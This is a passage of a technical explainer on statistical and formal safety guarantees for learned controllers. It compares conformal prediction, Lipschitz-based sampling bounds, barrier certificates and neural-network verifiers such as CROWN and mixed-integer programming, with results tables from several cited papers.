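Conformal prediction gives the same bound by ranking scores. Each starting state gets a score equal to minus the worst margin along its run, so a higher score is worse. If we draw N calibration states and one new state from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. It therefore exceeds the (k + 1)th highest calibration score with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1).

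This probability is an average over calibration draws. With 999 calibration states and k = 0, the average is 0.1 per cent, but the probability is higher for 37 per cent of draws. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence for the set actually computed. The share of scores above the threshold follows a Beta distribution, whose tail is the binomial sum above. Lin and Bansal prove more generally that one can rewrite split conformal prediction, the standard form with a separate calibration set, as scenario optimisation with some samples discarded.

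They apply the Beta distribution to the number of failures they observe, although it assumes that k was fixed before sampling. The binomial bound remains correct because, for a fixed set, it is the standard confidence bound on an unknown proportion. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares scenario optimisation and conformal prediction with the holdout method, which counts failures in a test set not used in training. For a trained network, the holdout method is the simplest way to understand all these guarantees.

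### What a small share can hide

In n dimensions, a ball with a fraction p of a larger ball's volume has p^{1/n} times its radius. The table gives this radius ratio for a ball-shaped failing region.

| Failing share | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Random tests can miss such regions. In twelve dimensions, a failing ball with 46 per cent of the radius holds 0.01 per cent of the volume, and 16,111 random runs all miss it with probability 0.20. To guarantee that no failing ball has more than a tenth of the radius, p must be 10⁻¹², which takes 1.6 × 10¹³ runs. Real failures need not form a ball, but they can cluster, as the undertrained network's errors did around one heading.

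A cluster of failing states matters most if the system spends its time there. Smith and colleagues note that their bounds hold for the sampling distribution, not for the states the drone meets in flight. If a share p of states fails under the sampling distribution, and no state is more than w times as likely in use as in sampling, then the failing share in use is at most wp. Suppose the samples fill a 12-dimensional ball uniformly, but the system always starts within 0.7 radii of the centre, also uniformly. That inner ball has 1.4 per cent of the volume, so w is 72 and a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 7.2 per cent.

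Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a shift between the calibration and test distributions if the ratio between them is known. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* instead scores the error of a model, so a new controller or starting distribution matters only if it changes that error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also combines conformal prediction with reachability, and makes no assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Standard conformal prediction still needs calibration data that resemble the data it is later applied to.

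Safety filters make the shift extreme. A filter that lets another controller act until V̂ falls to the certified level always hands over at the edge of the certified set. In a 12-dimensional ball, an outer shell with a thickness of 0.008 per cent of the radius contains 0.1 per cent of the volume, so every handover in this shell could fail without violating the bound. One remedy is to test the filter and the other controller together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the switch and derive a guarantee for the combined controller. It also compares single value networks with ensembles of independently trained ones.

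### From most states to every state

With a Lipschitz constant, random samples can rule out every violation of a safety condition, rather than only bound the share of states that violate it. Suppose the condition has the form q(x) ≥ 0, q has Lipschitz constant L, and q is at least m at every random sample. If q were negative at some state z, it would be below m throughout the ball of radius m/L around z. No such z can exist once there are enough samples to show that q is below m on a smaller share of the state space than that ball occupies.

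*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument for systems with unknown dynamics. For a box with sides of length 1, it sets the share to (m/L)^n, where the paper writes ε instead of m. The table uses m/L = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁷ and a condition fixed before sampling.

| Dimensions | (m/L)^n | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
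| 2 | 10⁻² | 1,604 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

These numbers are too low for Euclidean distance. The formula (m/L)^n is correct if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. At a corner of the box, only 1/2^n of a Euclidean ball lies inside, and the longer paper by Salamati and colleagues accounts for this. In twelve dimensions, the share of the box that the ball covers falls to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the number of samples rises to 5 × 10¹⁶. The two formulas agree for the shorter paper's example, where room temperature is the only state variable. If engineers can choose the states, a regular grid needs about 10¹⁵ points for the same claim and has no risk β.

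Salamati and colleagues also fit the barrier function to the samples, which makes the samples weaker evidence. They account for this by setting k = Q + 2 in the binomial rule, where Q is the number of coefficients. A quadratic function of twelve variables has 91 coefficients, which multiplies the number of samples required by about ten.

The exponential growth is not just a weakness of their proof. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how to estimate the set of states that a system can occupy at time T from random starts in a given set. They ask for an estimate that is within a distance r of the true set everywhere. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant a and the starting set has the volume of a ball of radius R, they prove that every method based on independent samples needs at least

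(e^{aT} R / r)^n × ln(1/(2β)) / 2^{n+1}

samples for some system. With n = 12, R/r = 10, aT = 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10¹³. A similar number is also sufficient, up to constants and logarithms, to come within r of every reachable state, provided that the starting set has no thin spikes and the sampling neglects no part of it. Without these conditions, a spike can stick out far from the rest of the set and still hold almost none of the probability.

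Liu and colleagues also measured the errors for a simulated robot arm. Their fitted slopes imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing each new starting state to search for extreme endpoints reduces these factors to 7 and 23. The lower bound doesn't apply to samples chosen this way, but the factor still grows with dimension.

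### Certificates learned from whole runs

Randomly sampling whole runs works better than randomly sampling single states for the one-step check. If the one-step condition fails at 0.1 per cent of states, a 1,000-step run whose states were independent random samples would include at least one failing state with probability 0.63. Even one failing state also invalidates the argument that the system stays in the set forever.

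*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) therefore treats each trajectory as one sample. Its algorithm trains a certificate whose conditions, if they hold along a trajectory, prove that this trajectory is safe, even if they fail elsewhere. The algorithm needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor separate test data. It tracks a subset of the trajectories that would produce the same certificate on its own. The remaining trajectories then act much like fresh tests, and the guarantee is stronger when the subset is small.

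Rickard and colleagues point out that their bounds, unlike those of Salamati and colleagues, need not grow exponentially with dimension. But Rickard and colleagues bound only the probability that the certificate fails on a new random trajectory, while Salamati and colleagues seek a condition that holds at every state.

Relying on a Lipschitz constant can require relatively few extra observations if the constant only has to cover gaps in time. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) extends the method to systems observed at separate moments. It tightens the condition on the barrier function's rate of change by an amount proportional to the longest gap between observations. Because time has one dimension, halving the gaps only doubles the number of observations.

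### Choosing between random tests and Lipschitz checks

Random simulation can be used even when the network and the policy are discontinuous and the dynamics are a black box. An exact safety value easily passes the simulation test, although it usually fails the one-step Lipschitz check because it has no margin at the boundary. Random simulation has also produced guarantees for systems with nine and twelve state variables, while Lipschitz certificates for whole regions have not gone beyond three or four.

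With a correct model, a loose Lipschitz constant or a coarse cover makes a Lipschitz check reject safe states, whereas a random test can accept unsafe states that its samples missed. Random tests also don't cover worst-case disturbances. Simulating random gusts of wind bounds the probability of failure under such gusts, but not under the worst sequence of gusts, which a Lipschitz tube covers. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

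Each simulation must also run long enough to reveal a collision. If the braking car starts 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it is still 5 m away after two seconds, so the start would be labeled safe in a two-second simulation even though the car can no longer avoid the wall. Running each simulation until the car stops prevents this error. For systems that never come to rest, the run should end in a set already known to be invariant.

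Random simulation is a sensible first test even for someone who wants a deterministic certificate. It takes far less time than building a cover, and in an accurate simulator, one failed run proves that the policy is unsafe from that run's starting state.

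## Is it better to bound the network region by region?

Bounding the network separately in each region usually certifies more than using a global Lipschitz constant, because a steep slope in one part of the state space doesn't loosen the bound elsewhere. Exact verifiers of this kind have proved learned safe sets invariant for systems with up to six state variables, but they need a model of the dynamics and a fairly small network. Without a model, sampled transitions and a Lipschitz constant can still be enough for certification if the barrier function is linear between the samples.

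### One box under two bounds

A ReLU network can match the braking car's value V = d − v²/10 at every multiple of 5 m/s up to 40:

V̂ = d − 0.5v − relu(v − 5) − relu(v − 10) − … − relu(v − 35).

Its global Lipschitz constant is 7.57, its maximum slope, which it reaches above 35 m/s. In the box of states with distances from 7.5 to 12.5 m and speeds from 0 to 5 m/s, V̂ is 8.75 at the centre and the corners are 3.54 away, so the global constant guarantees only that V̂ is at least 8.75 − 7.57 × 3.54 = −18. But every ReLU outputs zero in this box, so V̂ is d − 0.5v, and its minimum is 5. One local bound is therefore enough to show that V̂ is positive throughout the box, while a regular grid using the global constant would need 25 smaller boxes.

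The gain is much smaller where the network is steep. In a box of the same size between 35 and 40 m/s, V̂ falls at most 21 below its value at the centre, while the global constant allows a fall of 27. The remaining difference arises because a Lipschitz bound has to assume that V̂ falls fastest towards a corner. If V̂ depends on only one of n state variables, this assumption overestimates the fall across a cube by a factor of √n, or about 3.5 in twelve dimensions, even for a gradient-norm-preserving network.

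A Lipschitz constant that holds only inside the box recovers most of the gain. In the slow box the slope is 1.12, which guarantees a value of at least 4.8. Xu and Sivaranjani's layer-by-layer method computes such regional constants for larger networks.

### Linear bounds and splitting

In most boxes, some ReLUs are on at some states and off at others. The CROWN family of verifiers handles this in four steps:

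1. Compute a range [l, u] for the input z of each neuron over the box.
2. If the range excludes zero, replace the ReLU by z or by 0, which is exact. Otherwise, bound it from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and from below by αz, for some α between 0 and 1.
3. Substitute these lines back through the layers, which leaves one linear function of the state that is never above V̂ and another that is never below it.
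4. Minimise the lower function over the box. The minimum is its value at the centre minus the sum of each coefficient's size times the half-width along that axis.

The function V̂ = 0.2 + relu(x) − relu(x − 1) is never below 0.2 for x between −1 and 2. Both neurons can be on or off in this interval, so the verifier bounds each with a line. The best available lines are relu(x) ≥ x/3 and relu(x − 1) ≤ (x + 1)/3, which give V̂ ≥ −0.13. This does not show that V̂ is positive, so the verifier splits the interval at 0.5. On the left the second neuron is off, and the lower bound is 0.2. On the right the first neuron is on, and the lower bound is 0.7. Two intervals are therefore enough, whereas repeated halving with the global Lipschitz constant of 1 needs five.

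This procedure is called branch and bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, a verifier can split either the box or an undecided neuron, whose "on" and "off" states become separate cases. It stops when every case passes or one yields a counterexample.

Linear bounds can be worse than Lipschitz bounds if the region is a Euclidean ball. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to step 1, which encloses the neurons' joint inputs in a box. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball. Their method keeps the true shape of the set for longer, which raised the share of certified images by 17 to 57.5 per cent on five image classifiers trained without a Lipschitz penalty.

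### An early verifier for barrier functions

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) applies branch and bound to the continuous-time barrier condition, which limits how fast the function may fall. In each box, the verifier bounds the network, its gradient and the dynamics, then combines the worst case of each. It splits any box that fails, down to a minimum size. Training then continues with the centres of the boxes that still fail.

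For an inverted pendulum and a network of 36 neurons, this took 1,214 seconds, with each verification round taking about 16 seconds. A competing solver that searches for exact counterexamples had proved nothing after 5,312 seconds. Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier for a robot with four state variables, but they report verification times only for the pendulum. They suggest bounding nonlinear dynamics with Taylor models "or sampling", but only the Taylor models give a proof.

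Combining three separate worst cases is cautious, because they may occur at different states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bounds on the network, gradient and dynamics as linear functions of the state, so the errors can partly cancel. It refines a mesh of simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) and reports verifying larger networks than exact solvers can.

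### Verified safety values in up to six dimensions

Yang and colleagues verify a learned safety value instead of a barrier function. For a fixed policy with next state F(x), they prove two conditions at every state in a box:

- if V̂(x) ≥ 0, then ℓ(x) ≥ 0;
- if V̂(x) ≥ 0, then V̂(F(x)) ≥ 0.

They use mixed-integer programming to search for a state that violates either condition, giving each undecided ReLU a variable equal to 0 or 1. The solver branches on these variables rather than on boxes of states. If it finds no such state, the set V̂ ≥ 0 is safe and invariant under the policy. The proof needs no allowance for gaps between samples, only a margin larger than the solver's numerical tolerance. Avoiding that allowance matters because exact safety values leave almost no slack at the boundary.

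The choice of solver depends on the size of the network. In the published version of their paper, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) defend CROWN as the winning strategy in several years of the neural network verification competition. Yang and colleagues, however, argue that such methods were designed for image classifiers and do worse than basic mixed-integer programming on small networks, so they use CROWN only to compute the neurons' ranges.

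Training starts from the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.9. A fast search then looks for counterexamples, and training removes them. Once the search finds no more, the solver looks for counterexamples instead, and any it finds go back into training.

Three techniques make this practical. **Boundary-guided backtracking** redirects the search for counterexamples along the edge of the set, where most of them lie and where an ordinary gradient search gets stuck. **Entering state regularization** counteracts the set's tendency to shrink during training. It looks for states outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step, and raises their values. Adding such a state to an invariant set leaves the set invariant. For a robot arm, this increased the share of safe states inside the verified set from zero to 40 per cent. **Activation pattern alignment** penalises the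 network when two nearby states activate different neurons. The network then has fewer linear pieces, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

Yang and colleagues tested the framework on nine tasks, using value networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The third column of the table gives the share of the states safe under the policy that lie in the verified set, estimated from 100-step simulations. The other columns give how many seconds the final, successful check took under different training penalties. A dash means training hit its limit of two hours or 100,000 iterations.

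| Task | State variables | Share of safe states | No penalty | Weight decay | Signal-to-noise loss | Activation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.94 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.96 | 30 | 0.9 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.91 | 2,598 | 12 | 393 | 12 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 0.75 | 202 | 8.0 | 1,541 | 1.4 |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 0.91 | – | 141 | – | 2.9 |
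| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.40 | – | 133 | 1,009 | 172 |
| Point mass | 4 | 0.59 | 1,217 | 61 | – | 48 |
| Robot dog | 5 | 0.87 | – | 1,044 | – | 312 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 0.40 | 178 | 7.0 | 1,072 | 5.5 |

Training after the first stage took another 29 to 854 seconds, including failed checks. Check time depends on more than the number of state variables. The robot arm has six, but its dynamics are linear, so its check took 5.5 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for the cart and pole.

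The solver accepts only piecewise-linear functions, so for nonlinear systems Yang and colleagues replaced the dynamics and constraints with fitted ReLU networks. The proofs hold only for those fitted models, so a real cart may leave a set even if its model is proved to stay inside.

### A barrier built on the samples

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) requires no formula for the dynamics, only sampled transitions and a Lipschitz constant L_g. It connects the sampled states into a mesh of simplices and makes V̂ linear on each one. Such a function is equivalent to a ReLU network, but its values at the samples determine it, so an optimiser can choose those values directly under hard constraints.

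With the sign converted, the condition at every corner x of simplex i, with sampled successor x⁺, is

V̂(x⁺) > a_i V̂(x) + b L_g c_i.

Here b is the steepest slope of V̂ on any simplex, c_i is the longest edge of simplex i, and a_i ≥ 0 is a number the optimiser chooses for that simplex. If different corners use different controls, c_i also includes the distance between the controls.

Checking the corners is enough to cover the whole simplex. Any state y inside it is a weighted average of the corners, and because V̂ is linear on the simplex, V̂(y) is the same weighted average of the corner values. Each corner is at most c_i from y, so its successor is at most L_g c_i from y's successor, and V̂ differs between the two successors by at most b L_g c_i. Averaging the condition over the corners with the same weights then shows that V̂ at y's successor is greater than a_i V̂(y), which is nonnegative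 whenever V̂(y) is.

The theorem needs one more condition at the outer edge of the mesh. The method sets V̂ to a small negative constant outside the mesh, and b does not account for the jump. For example, if V̂ = 1 at every sample, then b = 0. With a_i = 0.5, the theorem's existing condition holds if every sampled successor stays inside the mesh, even if a state between the samples leaves it. Requiring V̂ to equal the outside constant along the edge would fix this. Linear systems on a rectangular domain avoid the problem because they map a state between samples to a point between the samples' successors.

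The method can need fewer data points than a uniform cover because c_i is local. The simplices can be large deep inside the safe set, where V̂ at the next state far exceeds the requirement. This advantage disappears on a uniform grid. In the plane, the longest edge of a triangle is twice the covering radius ε, so the correction is 2bL_g ε, compared with b(L_g + 1 − λ)ε for the earlier one-step check with decay λ. The simplex correction is smaller only if L_g is below 1 − λ. Covers can also be non-uniform, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete showed with their banded spacing.

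Strong and colleagues tested three systems with two state variables:

- For a linear system without control, they used 441 transitions.
- For a linear system with control, they tried 21 controls at each of 441 states. The resulting set came close to the largest possible one.
- For a nonlinear system, they used 10,201 transitions. The set was larger than the best level set of a simple quadratic Lyapunov function.

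They also let the program add samples where the condition was hardest to meet. On the first system, this run used 453 transitions, compared with 441 on the uniform grid, so it showed no saving.

The correction is large even with dense samples. In the nonlinear test, L_g = 4.05 and the grid spacing was 0.02, so L_g c_i is 0.115. The next value must exceed a_i V̂(x) by as much as V̂ can change over that distance. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their sets must therefore contract at the boundary, which excludes most exact safe sets. The usual triangulation also requires a lot of computation beyond about six variables, because it cuts each n-dimensional grid cube into n! simplices, which is 720 in six dimensions and 479 million in twelve.

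### Does Lipschitz training speed up verification?

No one appears to have published a comparison of the same verifier's run times on safety value functions trained with and without a hard Lipschitz limit. The table above has the closest evidence. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small and so tends to lower the Lipschitz constant, shortened every check that had finished without it, usually by a factor of 10 or more. The signal-to-noise loss, which is meant to make neurons stable under disturbances, often lengthened the checks, so a penalty that makes a network more robust does not necessarily make it easier to verify.

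An exact solver's running time depends more on the network's number of linear pieces than on its slope. Dividing the network's output by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times flatter but doesn't change the number of pieces. Yang and colleagues found that verification time was roughly proportional to the estimated number of pieces, which explains why activation alignment usually worked best.

Linear bounds may benefit more. If every layer has norm at most 1, a change of size ε in the state changes each neuron's input by at most ε, so any neuron whose input is farther than ε from zero stays on or off throughout the ball. With layers of norm 3, the input to a neuron in the fourth layer could change by 81ε. Chiu and colleagues report that earlier methods for Euclidean balls worked well on Lipschitz-regularised classifiers but often poorly on others. Their evidence is about the tightness of the bounds, not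 verification time.

The solver can handle MaxMin activations, since max{a, b} = a + relu(b − a) and min{a, b} = b − relu(b − a). Both use the same ReLU term, so each pair of neurons gives the solver one on/off choice instead of two.

Training can also make a network easier to verify without limiting its slope everywhere. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) does this by using the verifier's linear bounds as the training loss, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable in the weights.

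### When the model is only approximate

Exact verification is better when engineers have an accurate model and the network has a few dozen neurons per layer, because it needs no sampling margin. If they have only measured transitions, they need a method like that of Strong and colleagues, and the proof is only as reliable as the value used for L_g.

Many robots fall between these cases: they have a fitted model whose error has a known bound. A verifier can treat that error like a disturbance in the sampled check, by requiring V̂ at the predicted next state to be at least L_V times the error bound. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is then useful even in exact verification.
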